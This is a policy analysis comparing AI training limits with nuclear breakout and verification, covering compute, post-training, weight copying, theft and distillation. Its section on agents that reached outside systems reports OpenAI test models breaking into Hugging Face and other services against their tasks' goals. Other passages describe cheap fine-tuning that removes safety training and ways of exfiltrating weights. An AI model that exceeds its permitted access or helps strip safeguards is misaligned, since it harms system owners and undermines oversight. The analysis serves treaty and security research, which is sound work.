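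Missing material is also less of an obstacle for AI. Weapons-grade uranium has few civilian uses and governments guard it, whereas the chips that could run a forbidden model are already in data centres around the world, where they are used for chatbots, film recommendations and scientific computing. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* lists dual-use equipment as a similarity between AI and nuclear technology, since power reactors and enrichment plants also have peaceful uses. But it also notes that enriching uranium scatters distinctive particles, which inspectors can detect from some distance, and that AI has no obvious equivalent. Swabbing a server, for example, would not show which model it had been running.

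### The hardware for one copy and for a million

The amount of inference compute a violator needs depends on how many copies of the model it wants to run. The weights of a model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, take up about 1,000 gigabytes (GB). To run the model at a useful speed, an operator has to hold all of the weights in the chips' own fast memory. A standard AI server has eight chips. If they are Nvidia H200s, which have 141 GB each, the server has 1,128 GB of this memory, enough for one copy of the weights.

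One server is therefore just enough, with 128 GB left over as working memory for conversations and tasks in progress. If the operator compresses the weights to half a byte each, which usually reduces quality somewhat, they fit on four of these chips. The uncompressed weights would need two servers with older 80 GB chips.

A single server can also do a lot of work. A 1,000-token answer from DeepSeek-V3 takes about 7×10¹³ FLOP. If the server's chips run at only a tenth of the speed that the MIRI draft treaty assumes for an H100, it can produce about 11 such answers a second, or more than 900,000 a day. That would be plenty for a group of hackers or a laboratory that wanted help with a research programme.

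Running a model across a whole economy, or using it for very many research projects at once, takes far more hardware. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) cites an estimate by Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, that the chips used to train a leading model could then run "millions" of copies. "Copies" here means separate tasks in progress, and many can share one set of loaded weights. If each server handles 100 at a time, a million copies need 10,000 servers, or 80,000 chips. At roughly 10 kilowatts per server, they would draw about 100 megawatts before cooling. That is a large data centre, about a tenth the size of the Amazon campus that Belfield used as his example of a detectable one.

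A bomb requires a minimum amount of fissile material, whereas a violator who has a model's weights can start with one server and add more later. One copy may be enough for some dangers, such as a cyberattack on a particular target, while others depend on a very large number of copies running at once.

Chip controls can realistically catch only large-scale uses. Sastry and colleagues recommend exempting small-scale computing from regulation, partly to protect privacy. Even the MIRI draft's threshold of 16 H100s would probably not cover a server with eight H200s, which have more memory than H100s but about the same speed. That threshold makes sense for training, where 16 chips achieve little, but it allows enough hardware to run a model that someone else has trained.

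The comparison with a design also fits some holders of weights better than others. A thief or small group that downloads a model may have no chips and would have to buy or rent them. Renting one server can take less than a day, so this is a short delay unless cloud companies check what their customers run. A country that has just completed a huge training run already has the chips it trained on, and it can switch them to inference immediately unless inspectors have found and shut them down. In nuclear terms, it has the design and the uranium at the same time, so obtaining chips adds almost nothing to the remaining time.

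### Does heavier use of inference make weights less valuable?

Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, argues that weights are becoming less valuable on their own because developers now improve results through inference scaling as well as by training bigger models. Inference scaling means letting a model do more computation on each request, for example by reasoning at length before it answers. OpenAI's o1, announced in September 2024, was an early example, and its scores on a difficult mathematics test rose as it used more computation per question.

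Ord asks what would happen if training computation levelled off at around that of GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, while the inference used for each task grew by a factor of 100. A thief would still save the cost of training but would have to pay the full cost of inference, which at scale would be most of the total. Stealing the weights would become much less attractive, and so would downloading an open-weight model. A given set of chips could also run only one-hundredth as many copies.

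The figures from the trillion-parameter example show what this would mean in practice:

| | Ordinary inference | 100 times as much inference per task |
|---|---|---|
| Answers per day from one server | Over 900,000 | Over 9,000 |
| Copies running at once on 80,000 chips | 1 million | 10,000 |
| Chips needed for a million copies | 80,000 | 8 million |
| Power for a million copies, before cooling | About 100 megawatts | About 10,000 megawatts |

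This is a huge obstacle for someone who wants a million copies, because 10,000 megawatts is the output of about ten large nuclear reactors, and nobody could assemble that many chips quickly or in secret. But 9,000 answers a day is still more than enough for someone with one server and a few hard questions. Ord himself says that a thief who cares about only a few tasks, such as getting information needed for a chemical or biological weapon, may even benefit from inference scaling, because more models could reach the necessary level.

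That exception matters for an agreement that limits training. Ord cites an estimate that ten times as much inference can improve results about as much as three to ten times as much training computation, although the gains tend to level off after a few tenfold increases. If the relationship held for two such increases, 100 times as much inference would improve results about as much as 9 to 100 times as much training computation. With that much more inference, a model trained at a legal limit of 10²⁴ FLOP could match, on some tasks, a forbidden model trained with 10²⁵ or even 10²⁶, so forbidden weights would offer less of an advantage, partly because permitted weights would be more dangerous.

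Ord has become slightly more cautious about the argument. The original abstract, in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), said that rapid inference scaling would "lower the importance" of securing weights, while the October 2025 version says it would "somewhat" lower it. His conclusion also depends on developers using the extra inference to serve customers. They can instead use it in training, by having a model reason at length and training the next model on the results. He mentions reports that OpenAI may have trained o3 partly on o1's output. Inference used this way ends up stored in the weights, which would make them more worth stealing.

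The most common reply to Ord is that inference keeps getting cheaper. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* agrees with much of his analysis, but notes that the cost of a given level of capability falls rapidly, so the burden may not last. *How Fast is Algorithmic Progress in AI Inference* cites an Epoch finding that prices for a given quality have fallen by a factor of 10 to 1,000 per year. A hundredfold increase in cost would disappear in two years at the slower rate and in eight months at the faster one.

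This reply is weaker for stolen weights than for AI in general. Prices at a given quality fall partly because developers release new, smaller models that do as well as older, larger ones. Someone with a fixed set of weights benefits from cheaper chips and better software, but not from these newer models. Some of the fall may come from companies cutting their profit margins. The same analysis found that prices fell significantly less for openly licensed models, where competition presumably keeps margins thin. So the cost of running one stolen model probably falls more slowly than the headline figures imply, though nobody seems to have measured it separately.

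Researchers also disagree about whether the most capable models are getting more expensive to use. METR, a research organisation, measures AI agents by the length of the tasks they can complete, defined as the time a person would need. That length has grown exponentially, and Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially*, found moderate evidence that the agents' hourly cost was rising too. But Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found that the cost of the AI's work relative to what a person would charge for the same task had not increased across successive leading models. The trend in task length barely slowed even when Redwood capped spending at 1/32 of the human cost.

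Part of the disagreement is about what counts as inference scaling. A task that takes a person a week needs more computation than one that takes an hour because it involves more work. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* proposes using the term only when the AI's cost rises as a share of the human cost. That seems the better test of whether stolen weights would be profitable to run. If the share is flat and well below one, as Redwood found, a thief who can get chips could still undercut human labour, and Ord's hundredfold burden has not yet arisen. A government racing to use a forbidden model before other countries react would care less about either measure, because it could afford to run the model at a loss. It would be limited by the number of chips it could keep running.

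## From a finished training run to a usable dangerous capability

After the main training run, a violator still has to turn the base model into a system that can carry out a dangerous task from start to finish. This work is the closest AI equivalent of weaponization, and it has four main parts: post-training, elicitation (finding the prompts, tools and settings that get the best results from the model), building the software around the model, and securing chips to run it.

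The earlier formula for the time to a bomb, max(M, N) + C, applies fairly well to AI. M becomes the length of the training run, N the time for work that can go ahead without the weights, and C the time for work that needs them. Much of the work in the table belongs in N.

| Step | What it needs | What a developer can prepare before the run ends | What an outsider could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-training | Chips, example data, practice tasks with answers that software can check | The data, the tasks and a method tested on smaller models | Power use at a data centre that was already busy |
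| Elicitation | Inference compute, test tasks, people who know the subject | Tests and prompts, tried out on permitted models | Very little, because it looks like ordinary use |
| Software around the model | Programmers | Nearly all of it | Almost nothing |
| Chips to run the model | Anything from one server to a large data centre | Everything, if the training chips stay available | Purchases, rentals or construction, if the holder needs new chips |

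### Post-training

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) is the best public record of timing. It describes a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, and reports how many days each stage took, which developers rarely do. The larger model has 32 billion weights and was trained on about 5.5 trillion tokens of text in its main run. At the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token, that run used about 1.1×10²⁴ FLOP, just over the MIRI draft's limit on training. Olmo 3 is therefore a good stand-in for a model that barely violates the limit.

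Base training took about 47 days, mostly on 1,024 H100 chips. Post-training took about nine more days. The team spent two days fine-tuning the model on worked examples, then trained it on pairs of better and worse answers. This second stage was short, but unstable equipment stretched it over multiple days. Reinforcement learning took about five days, including at least one lost to technical problems. The team spent much of the nine days comparing settings and testing the results.

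The team had already worked out its methods on models with 7 billion weights or fewer, so the nine days don't include most of the research. A violator could prepare in the same way without breaking the limit, since the 7-billion-weight version of Olmo 3 took only about 2.5×10²³ FLOP to train.

The improvement also continued past nine days. After the release, the team continued its best reinforcement learning run for another 21 days on 224 chips, which produced a better model, Olmo 3.1. That version solves 96.2% of the problems in MATH, a set of competition mathematics questions, compared with 43.8% for the base model. The two scores come from different test set-ups, so the gap only roughly measures what post-training added. Still, someone who tested only the base model would have badly underestimated what it could do after post-training.

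Post-training seems to be taking a growing share of the computation. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) put fine-tuning at typically less than 1% of the cost of the original training, and Ansari later gave the same figure. Some recent models are still close to that. *EngGPT2* (2026), a technical report on the open model of the same name, gives about 4,000 chip-hours for post-training out of roughly 250,000 in total. But the extra 21 days for Olmo 3.1 alone used about 11% as many chip-hours as base training. In experiments with very small models, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that the best share for reinforcement learning rose from about 20% of all computation at 50 million weights to about 28% at 680 million. This result can't be confidently extrapolated to models a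 thousand times larger, but it suggests that "under 1%" is out of date for models that reason at length.

If reinforcement learning takes a quarter of the total computation, a 60-day main run needs another 20 days on the same chips. The extra stage could take much longer, because reinforcement learning uses chips inefficiently. Olmo 3's base training ran at about 41% of the chips' rated speed, whereas post-training for *EngGPT2* stayed well below 10%. If the main run reached 41% and reinforcement learning only 10%, the 20 days would become about 80. Large developers presumably do better, but post-training could still take a long time, which would give other countries more time.

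The inefficiency also weakens a limit expressed in FLOP. At a tenth of the chips' rated speed, the extra run for Olmo 3.1 performed about 4×10²² operations, less than half of what the MIRI draft allows for post-training. Inspectors who estimated the run's size by counting chips and days might overestimate it. They would also have trouble recognising it as training, because in reinforcement learning the model spends much of its time generating answers, as it does when it serves customers.

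### Drawing out abilities

A model can often do more than its first tests show. Davidson and colleagues reviewed techniques for improving a trained model, such as giving it a web browser or having it choose among many attempted solutions, and estimated how much training computation would have produced the same improvement. For most techniques, the estimate was more than five times the original computation, and for some it was more than 20 times, although the improvements were usually limited to particular kinds of task. On a coding test, one program that organised a model's work as an agent matched the effect of using more than ten times the training computation. It needed no further training, but it made each use about 80 times as expensive.

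Those estimates came from other people's published results on models that are now old. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models from the leading companies, has more recent evidence. AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures models by task length, as METR does, but uses hacking tasks and an 80% success rate. For the best models, raising the limit on each attempt from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million increased that length from roughly two hours to 14. The testers only let the models work for longer, without changing the weights.

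This improvement needs almost no preparation and little money. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, an attempt with the 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. The models solved about 8% of the tasks only after passing 10 million tokens, so a developer who stopped its tests there would not have known that the models could solve those tasks.

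Extra computation helps some tasks much more than others. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, compared the usual limits with much larger ones:

| Test | Usual limit (tokens) | Larger limit (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert academic questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
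| TerminalBench (tasks on a computer's command line) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on the first two tests varied a lot between models, and the FrontierMath set contained only 12 problems. The gains in software engineering may be small partly because the usual limits were already generous. On HealthBench, though, the models hardly improved even with a limit more than 600 times the usual one.

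Feedback seems to explain some of the difference. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated attempts added about 25 points when the software told the model whether each answer was right, and about 9 when it did not. AISI likewise thinks extra computation helps most where an agent can check its own work. An agent attacking a network usually gets quick feedback on whether it got in, but testing a model's proposed change to a pathogen requires an experiment. Drawing out a dangerous biological ability would therefore probably take longer than drawing out a hacking one.

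### Software and chips

An agent needs software that passes its commands to a computer, returns the results and keeps track of what it has done. McFadyen and colleagues used the same simple software for six models that two companies released over ten months. When a model's working memory filled up, the software replaced the older material with a summary so that the model could continue. The developers of a forbidden model could build something similar, test it on permitted models and connect the new model on the day it was ready. There seem to be no published figures for how long the building and testing take, but they add no delay if they are finished before the training run ends.

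Anyone who wanted to use a model for a dangerous task would still have to test that particular model on that task. According to AISI, newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30% of tasks, depending on the set of tests. A plan that worked with last year's model might therefore need changes.

Finding chips for these tests adds little delay, since one server may be enough. Someone who needs a new data centre faces a much longer wait, though its length is unclear. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from MIRI (Barnett and Scher, 2025), lists as open research questions how long an actor would need to build a data centre, make its own chips or reach a given level of AI capability.

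### Dangerous abilities before the end of training

The formula assumes that C starts when M ends, but AI developers do not have to wait that long. They save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training and can test or use any of them. Uranium enriched to half the necessary level will not work in the intended bomb, but a partly trained model works to some extent and may already be able to do the dangerous task.

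Anthropic's staff used a version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities, for six weeks before the company announced it. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), early signs during training suggested that the model would be very capable, so the company reviewed its behaviour for 24 hours before making an early version widely available to staff on 24 February 2026. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April and gave access only to selected partners, for defensive security work. No one would have needed time to remove the safety training, because a version without safeguards already existed during training.

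AISI tested two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the first checkpoint completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later checkpoint completed it in 6 of 10. The later checkpoint also completed "Cooling Tower", a second simulation that no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

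With only ten attempts, the later checkpoint would come out at least this far ahead almost one time in five even if the two were equally good. But other tests also suggest that the later checkpoint is more capable. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) identifies it as the version that partners received, and combines about 15 sets of cybersecurity tests into one index. On that index, the partners' version was about seven months ahead of the recent trend. The early version was close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was two to three months ahead. This would put the two checkpoints about four months of ordinary progress apart, with a wide margin of error.

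Neither Anthropic nor AISI says how much training separated the checkpoints, so nobody can calculate a weekly rate of improvement. The improvement still matters for inspectors, because testing one checkpoint does not establish what the same model will be able to do later.

### Agents that reached outside systems before release

In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during OpenAI's own cybersecurity tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* attributes most of the activity to an internal research model running with reduced safeguards, and says the models' actions were contrary to the goals of their assigned tasks. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI says its own AI models broke out of testing* (2026), the activity also involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which was publicly available by the time OpenAI disclosed its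 own role on 21 July. OpenAI's president told Fortune (2026) that the company had named two models out of "a combination of different models", so the internal model may not account for all of the activity.

The dates show how early this happened. OpenAI says in its technical report that it began reinforcement learning runs for several research models in May and June, and that one of these models eventually drove the incident. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, quotes a timeline in which a run for an experimental, unreleased model, probably the same one, began on 7 May. In late May an internal team saw models in testing reach the open internet, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity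 by agents on 27 June, but staff decided they did not need to stop the evaluation. The agents also got into the systems of a customer of Modal Labs, another technology company, and into an account at a service OpenAI has not named.

If the 7 May date refers to this model, about seven weeks passed between the start of reinforcement learning and the alert, and the breach came within the next five weeks. OpenAI never released the model. In an update on 28 July, OpenAI (2026) called it a prototype never intended for the public and said it had since deactivated and encrypted the model.

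In this case, post-training, testing and real effects on outside systems overlapped. An agreement whose clock started at a model's release would have missed it, and one whose clock started at the end of all training might have missed it too, although the public dates do not show whether the model's training was complete by July. The dates also do not show that a base model is dangerous before its main training run ends, because reinforcement learning normally starts from a finished base model.

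OpenAI's staff also misjudged a warning weeks before the breach, even though they had full access to their own systems. Foreign inspectors would probably have had less information.

### How this differs from building a bomb

Like nuclear weaponization, turning a trained model into a usable dangerous capability needs little space, gives outsiders little to see and can partly overlap with the step before it. But a bomb-maker eventually has to move its uranium out of the enrichment plant, which may alert other countries, while an AI developer can do all the work in the data centre where it trained the model, using the same chips.

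Doing post-training in the same data centre as the training run could help inspectors as well as the violator. IAEA staff who watched the centrifuges at Natanz learned nothing about work on detonators in another building. Inspectors with access to a data centre during a training run could also monitor post-training there, if the agreement let them stay and they could tell post-training from ordinary use.

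A test of an AI capability is also much easier to hide than a nuclear explosion. A developer can run a simulated attack inside its own building for a few dollars, change something and try again the same afternoon. The developer can therefore become fairly sure the capability works without giving any public sign, which a first-time bomb-maker cannot do.

A model can have a dangerous capability without anyone having used it to cause harm. AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders, and the models were not penalised for setting off alarms, so the results show what Mythos Preview can do against small, poorly defended networks. Epoch AI notes that the launch of GPT-5.5, which performed about as well as the early checkpoint, did not lead to a cyber catastrophe. Partners used Mythos Preview to find flaws in their own software. Across 21 notable organisations, reports of serious flaws were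 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May, though greater spending on the search may explain part of the increase. In the Hugging Face breach, however, the agents entered real systems without permission. For a biological weapon, someone would still have to make and release the pathogen, and the time that takes does not depend on the model.

Nobody seems to have published a measured time from the end of a training run to a usable dangerous capability. The nearest figures measure other things:

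| Interval | Length | Why it does not answer the question |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, end of base training to first finished version | About 9 days | The result was a general reasoning model, and the team was not trying to produce a dangerous ability |
| Mythos Preview, first wide internal use to announcement | 6 weeks | The model was already usable at the start, and the end of its main training run is not public |
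| OpenAI's research model, probable start of reinforcement learning to the alert | About 7 weeks | It starts before the end of training, and agents had reached the internet earlier |

For a well-prepared developer with a model the size of Olmo 3, one to three weeks seems a reasonable guess for C, most of it for post-training. A leading model might need months of reinforcement learning before it could do the most demanding tasks. For an easier task, a snapshot taken during the training run might already be good enough, in which case no further time would be needed after the run.

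## What copying does to the comparison

However long post-training and preparation take, other countries may want to use that time to bring the forbidden weights under control. With uranium, inspectors can measure a stockpile, seal it or watch it leave the country, and an air force can try to destroy it. These methods rely on uranium being in only one place at a time. Copying a file leaves the original intact, so all of these methods are less effective for weights.

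### Material accountancy

The IAEA's basic safeguard is a form of bookkeeping called material accountancy. The operator of a plant records all the nuclear material that enters and leaves an area, takes stock from time to time, and compares the two. Inspectors check the figures with their own measurements. The comparison uses one equation:

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + additions − removals) − closing stock

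The US Department of Energy's glossary entry *Material Unaccounted for* gives the formula MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE. PB and PE are the physical inventories at the beginning and end of the period, X is total additions, and Y is total removals. The part in brackets is the amount that should be there according to the records.

The next table applies the equation to two secret violations. In one, a state takes 48.6 kg of 60%-enriched uranium from a store, enough for one weapon after further enrichment. In the other, someone copies a model's weights from a server.

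| | 60% uranium in a store | Weights on a server |
|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | 400 kg | 1 copy |
| Recorded additions | 50 kg | 0 |
| Recorded removals | 30 kg | 0 |
| Expected closing stock | 420 kg | 1 copy |
| Closing stock that inspectors find | 371.4 kg | 1 copy |
| Unaccounted for | 48.6 kg | 0 |

Missing uranium shows up as a shortfall in an inventory, but copying weights leaves the originals in place, so the shortfall would be zero even if someone had made fifty copies.

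Inspectors can check a file more exactly than they can measure uranium. Where a plant handles material as a gas, liquid or powder, the IAEA expects some to be unaccounted for because measurements are imperfect. For enrichment plants it expects an uncertainty of about 0.2%, which is 10 kg for a plant with 5,000 kg of U-235 in its records. For a file, software can compute a short fingerprint, called a hash, that changes if even one bit changes. A matching hash shows that the file is complete and unaltered, but it doesn't show whether another copy exists.

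Nuclear material isn't perfectly conserved either, since reactors create plutonium. The IAEA records the new plutonium as an addition, under "nuclear production". An operator could try to underreport it, but the amount depends on how hard the reactor has been running, which inspectors can estimate from the temperature and flow of its cooling water. An operator could likewise record each new copy of a model as an addition. But copying a file takes very little electricity and uses up no material, so inspectors would have no physical measurement to check the operator's count against.

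### Seals

The IAEA uses seals and cameras to maintain continuity of knowledge between inspectors' visits. A seal shows whether someone has opened a container, but doesn't prevent them from opening it. Some seals use a loop of fibre-optic cable and a battery-powered circuit that records each opening. If the seal is intact when the inspectors return, they have less need to measure the contents again.

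Inspectors could seal a server in a similar way if they also disconnected it from every network, but they would have to do both before anyone made another copy of the weights. In practice, they would probably have to control the data centre during the training run, because developers save checkpoints throughout.

A broken seal is also a much bigger problem for weights than for uranium. When a seal on a uranium container breaks, the IAEA measures the material to find out whether any was taken. If it is all there, the gap in monitoring no longer matters much. Checking a server after its seal has failed reveals very little, because the weights will be there whether or not someone copied them.

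Grossi said in June 2026 that the "widespread impression" was that Iran's missing 60% enriched uranium was still near the Isfahan enrichment plant, The Times of Israel reported. If inspectors got in and found all of it there, that later measurement could largely resolve what happened to the stockpile, despite more than a year without monitoring.

Even if inspectors never find Iran's missing enriched uranium, they know it is enough for roughly ten bombs. Unless Iran has secretly enriched more, that is the upper limit. The number of copies of a model would have no such limit after a year without monitoring, or even an hour.

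### Removing or destroying a stockpile

The JCPOA capped Iran's stock of enriched uranium, so Iran had to get rid of most of it. On 28 December 2015 a ship left for Russia with more than 25,000 pounds (about 11 tonnes) of low-enriched uranium materials, including all of Iran's 20% uranium that was not already in fuel plates for a research reactor. Iran received natural uranium in exchange, some of it from Kazakhstan, and Norway helped pay for the arrangement. In *Secretary of State Kerry's Update on Progress Toward Implementation Day of JCPOA* (2015), Kerry said that this shipment more than tripled Iran's breakout time. The enrichment formula gives a somewhat smaller increase for the stockpile cap alone, from 2.8 months to 6.5.

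After the shipment, the IAEA still had to verify that Iran had no more than 300 kg. This step would fail for weights. A government could hand over its drives, or delete the files while inspectors watched, but it could not prove that no other copy existed.

A partial reduction also achieves much less with model weights than with uranium. Removing 97% of a uranium stockpile removes about 97% of the bombs that a state could make from it. Deleting 97 of 100 copies of a model leaves the holder just as capable, because it can replace them by copying any of the remaining three. An agreement could therefore cap uranium above zero, but a cap on copies of a forbidden model would have to be zero to do much good.

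Military force has the same limitation. Suppose a state divides ten bombs' worth of uranium equally among ten stores, and an attack has an independent 90% chance of destroying each one. On average, the state will have enough left for one bomb. If each store contains a copy of a model instead, there is about a 65% chance that at least one copy survives, and one is enough to replace the rest. To reduce that chance to 5%, the attacker would have to know about all ten stores and have about a 99.5% chance of destroying each one.

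This comparison slightly overstates how well force works against uranium. The June 2025 strikes badly damaged Iran's enrichment plants but also contributed to the IAEA losing track of the uranium. An attack on a data centre might similarly destroy thousands of chips without eliminating the weights. The chips may be the better target, because the state cannot copy them.

### How long a copy takes

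Mistral AI's documentation for its open-weight model *Mistral Large 4* (2026) lists 1.05 trillion parameters. Stored at one byte each, the weights take up 1.05 terabytes (TB), or 8.4 trillion bits. A network link that carries 10 gigabits (10 billion bits) per second would transfer them in 14 minutes.

| Speed of the link | Time to copy 1.05 TB |
|---|---|
| 100 gigabits per second | 84 seconds |
| 10 gigabits per second | 14 minutes |
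| 1 gigabit per second | 2 hours 20 minutes |
| 100 megabits per second | 23 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 10 days |

These are minimum times, since real links rarely run at full speed. Storing each weight in two bytes instead of one would double the times, and compressing each weight to half a byte would halve them. The weights also fit on a drive small enough to carry out of the building in a pocket.

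A second uranium bomb takes at least as much material as the first, which at the JCPOA's limits meant about 14 more months of enrichment. Copying a model's weights over a 10-gigabit link takes 14 minutes, and the recipient can then make more copies. If every holder sent a copy to one new person in each round, there would be 1,024 copies after ten rounds, or two hours and 20 minutes.

The significant quantity, the one-bomb yardstick, is useful because a state with five of them can make roughly five bombs. This doesn't carry over to weights, because anyone with one copy can make more. There is only one threshold to cross, and the number of stored copies is a poor measure of the danger. The number that can run at once matters more, and that depends on the available chips.

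Copying also shortens the period in which other countries know where to act. Moving weapons-grade uranium out of an enrichment plant takes vehicles and containers and leaves an empty store. A developer could copy its weights to a hidden server within minutes and leave the originals where inspectors expect to find them. It could also copy a checkpoint before training finishes.

### Theft, open release and distillation

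A thief who copies a model's weights gets the same model as the owner, who may not notice because nothing is missing. An early leak involved LLaMA, Meta's family of language models. In February 2023, Meta announced that it would share the weights with approved researchers, and about a week later someone posted them on a public file-sharing network. Meta asked websites to take down copies, but people had already downloaded the files and could share them again. The largest LLaMA model had 65 billion parameters and took up about 130 gigabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in under two minutes.

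LLaMA was far weaker than current models, and Meta had already given the weights to many outsiders. The leak is therefore much better evidence of what happens after a copy becomes public than of how hard it would be to steal weights from a well-guarded data centre. The leak resembles the spread of the Khan network's electronic bomb designs.

When a developer releases weights openly, people can copy them without stealing them. Mistral AI first offered Mistral Large 4 as a preview on its own servers on 6 October 2026, then put the weights online on 29 October, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*. During the preview, the company could cut off a user who misused the model, but it lost that control once people had downloaded the weights. Its licence requires a separate commercial agreement from anyone who wants to offer the model as a service, but licence terms are unlikely to deter someone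 planning a cyberattack.

Safety training also offers limited protection after release. Mistral AI says its model refuses 96.6% of malicious requests about cyberattacks but admits the model could make real attacks easier. Anyone with the weights can retrain the model to refuse less. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites a 2024 experiment in which fine-tuning on as few as ten examples, at a cost of less than $0.20, undermined a model's safety training. The method worked on one of OpenAI's closed models as well as on an open one from Meta. OpenAI can stop offering fine-tuning to a customer, which Meta cannot do once someone has downloaded the weights.

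Open models are also close behind the best closed ones, trailing by about four months according to a May 2026 estimate from Epoch AI. This is an average difference in ability, and their developers close the gap partly through their own research and training. The estimate suggests that a developer's lead can be short even if nobody steals anything. Under an agreement to limit training, the gap would matter most if the limit took effect after dangerous models existed, because similar open models might soon follow or already be available.

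Distillation has no close nuclear counterpart, because a state cannot use another state's uranium to improve its own without obtaining it. A company can distill its own secret model by training a weaker one on its answers to a large number of questions, and an outsider can do the same with a competitor's model without getting the weights. The resulting imitation may be good at some tasks and poor at others.

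Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude models. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of these, Moonshot AI over 3.4 million, and DeepSeek over 150,000. The developers mainly wanted to copy Claude's skills in reasoning, coding and using software tools. DeepSeek reportedly had Claude write out step-by-step reasoning for finished answers and grade other answers to provide scores for reinforcement learning.

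Blocking accounts had limited effect because the developers bought access through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of ordinary customers. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Still, Anthropic noticed the campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, so an alert company can sometimes catch distillation while it is happening.

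These figures come from Anthropic's own records, which outsiders cannot check. Anthropic also competes with the three developers and supports the export controls that limit their access to chips. Anthropic reports no measurement of how much their models improved. If the answers averaged 1,000 tokens, 16 million of them would contain 16 billion tokens, about 0.3% of the text in Olmo 3's main training run. Distillation on this scale probably supplements a developer's own expensive training rather than replacing it.

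Distillation is harder to stop at the network than theft of the weights. Those 16 billion tokens would be about 64 GB of plain text, roughly a sixteenth the size of Mistral Large 4's weights, and would leave the data centre as ordinary answers to customers. But outsiders can distil only a model they can query, so if a violator keeps its forbidden model secret, they might steal the weights but can't distil the model.

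### What still limits a copied model

Someone who obtains a copy still faces several limits, and how strong they are depends on who that person or organisation is:

| Limit | A state that trained the model | A company subject to enforcement | A thief or small group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Strong only if inspectors find and shut down its chips | Strong for large-scale use | Strong for large-scale use, weak for one server |
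| Restrictions on large transfers | Weak, because the state controls the building | Fairly strong if outsiders control the network links | Strong before the theft, useless afterward |
| Old weights losing value | Weak if the agreement also holds back its rivals | Fairly strong for commercial use | Weak if the model can already do the intended task |

Chips are the most important limit, because copying the weights does not produce more of them. Someone with a thousand copies of a model and one server can run only as much as someone with one copy and the same server.

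The chips needed for large-scale use are also concentrated in a few places. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites research that found public cloud data centres with AI chips in only 30 countries. An estimate in the same paper puts about three-quarters of the world's AI computing power in the United States and about 15% in China. For a company, large-scale use usually means buying or renting chips from suppliers that keep records. Ansari rates monitoring through cloud billing records as possible now, because cloud companies already log the number and type of chips each customer uses. These records do not cover a company's own data centres or combine a customer's use across providers.

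Other ways of monitoring chips are less ready. Software has identified AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic, but nobody has tested it systematically against a customer trying to fool it. It was also designed to recognise training, whereas someone who has copied a finished model may only need to run it. Chips that securely record their own computations would need 18 months to four years of development, then about four more years to become widespread.

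A thief needs so few chips that even good records may not help. The published instructions for Mistral Large 4 all show it running on eight chips, the number in one standard server. Between October 2024 and May 2025, one smuggling network moved at least $160 million in restricted Nvidia chips, according to American prosecutors cited in *The Open-Weight Paradox*. At an assumed $30,000 each, that would be about 5,300 chips, enough for more than 600 such servers. The network's size suggests that a well-funded group could get one server even under strict controls. Smuggling the 10,000 servers needed to run a million copies would take a much larger operation.

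Restrictions on large transfers are most useful before a theft. A data centre could limit how fast data leaves the machines that store the weights, so that copying them would take days instead of minutes and would set off an alarm. This works best where normal traffic is small. The server in the earlier example, producing 900,000 answers of 1,000 tokens a day, sends out about 3.6 GB of text daily, so a sudden transfer of 1.05 TB would equal more than nine months of its output. But a data centre with 10,000 such servers sends out about 36 TB a day, and a thief who spread the transfer over a month would add about 0.1% to the traffic. Inspectors would therefore need to watch the machines holding the weights as well as the building's main connection.

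A company might accept such restrictions as a condition of running a data centre. A state that has decided to cheat can remove the limits or carry a drive out of the building, unless foreign inspectors control every exit. Transfer limits mostly defend against outsiders and disloyal employees, and do much less to stop a government that owns the site.

Old weights lose value fastest in a competitive market. If the four-month gap persists, a company that stole a leading model would have only about four months to sell something unusual before rivals could download a similar model for free. A successful agreement would hold those rivals back, so the stolen model would keep its value for longer. A thief who wants to carry out one particular attack may not care how long the model stays ahead of free ones.

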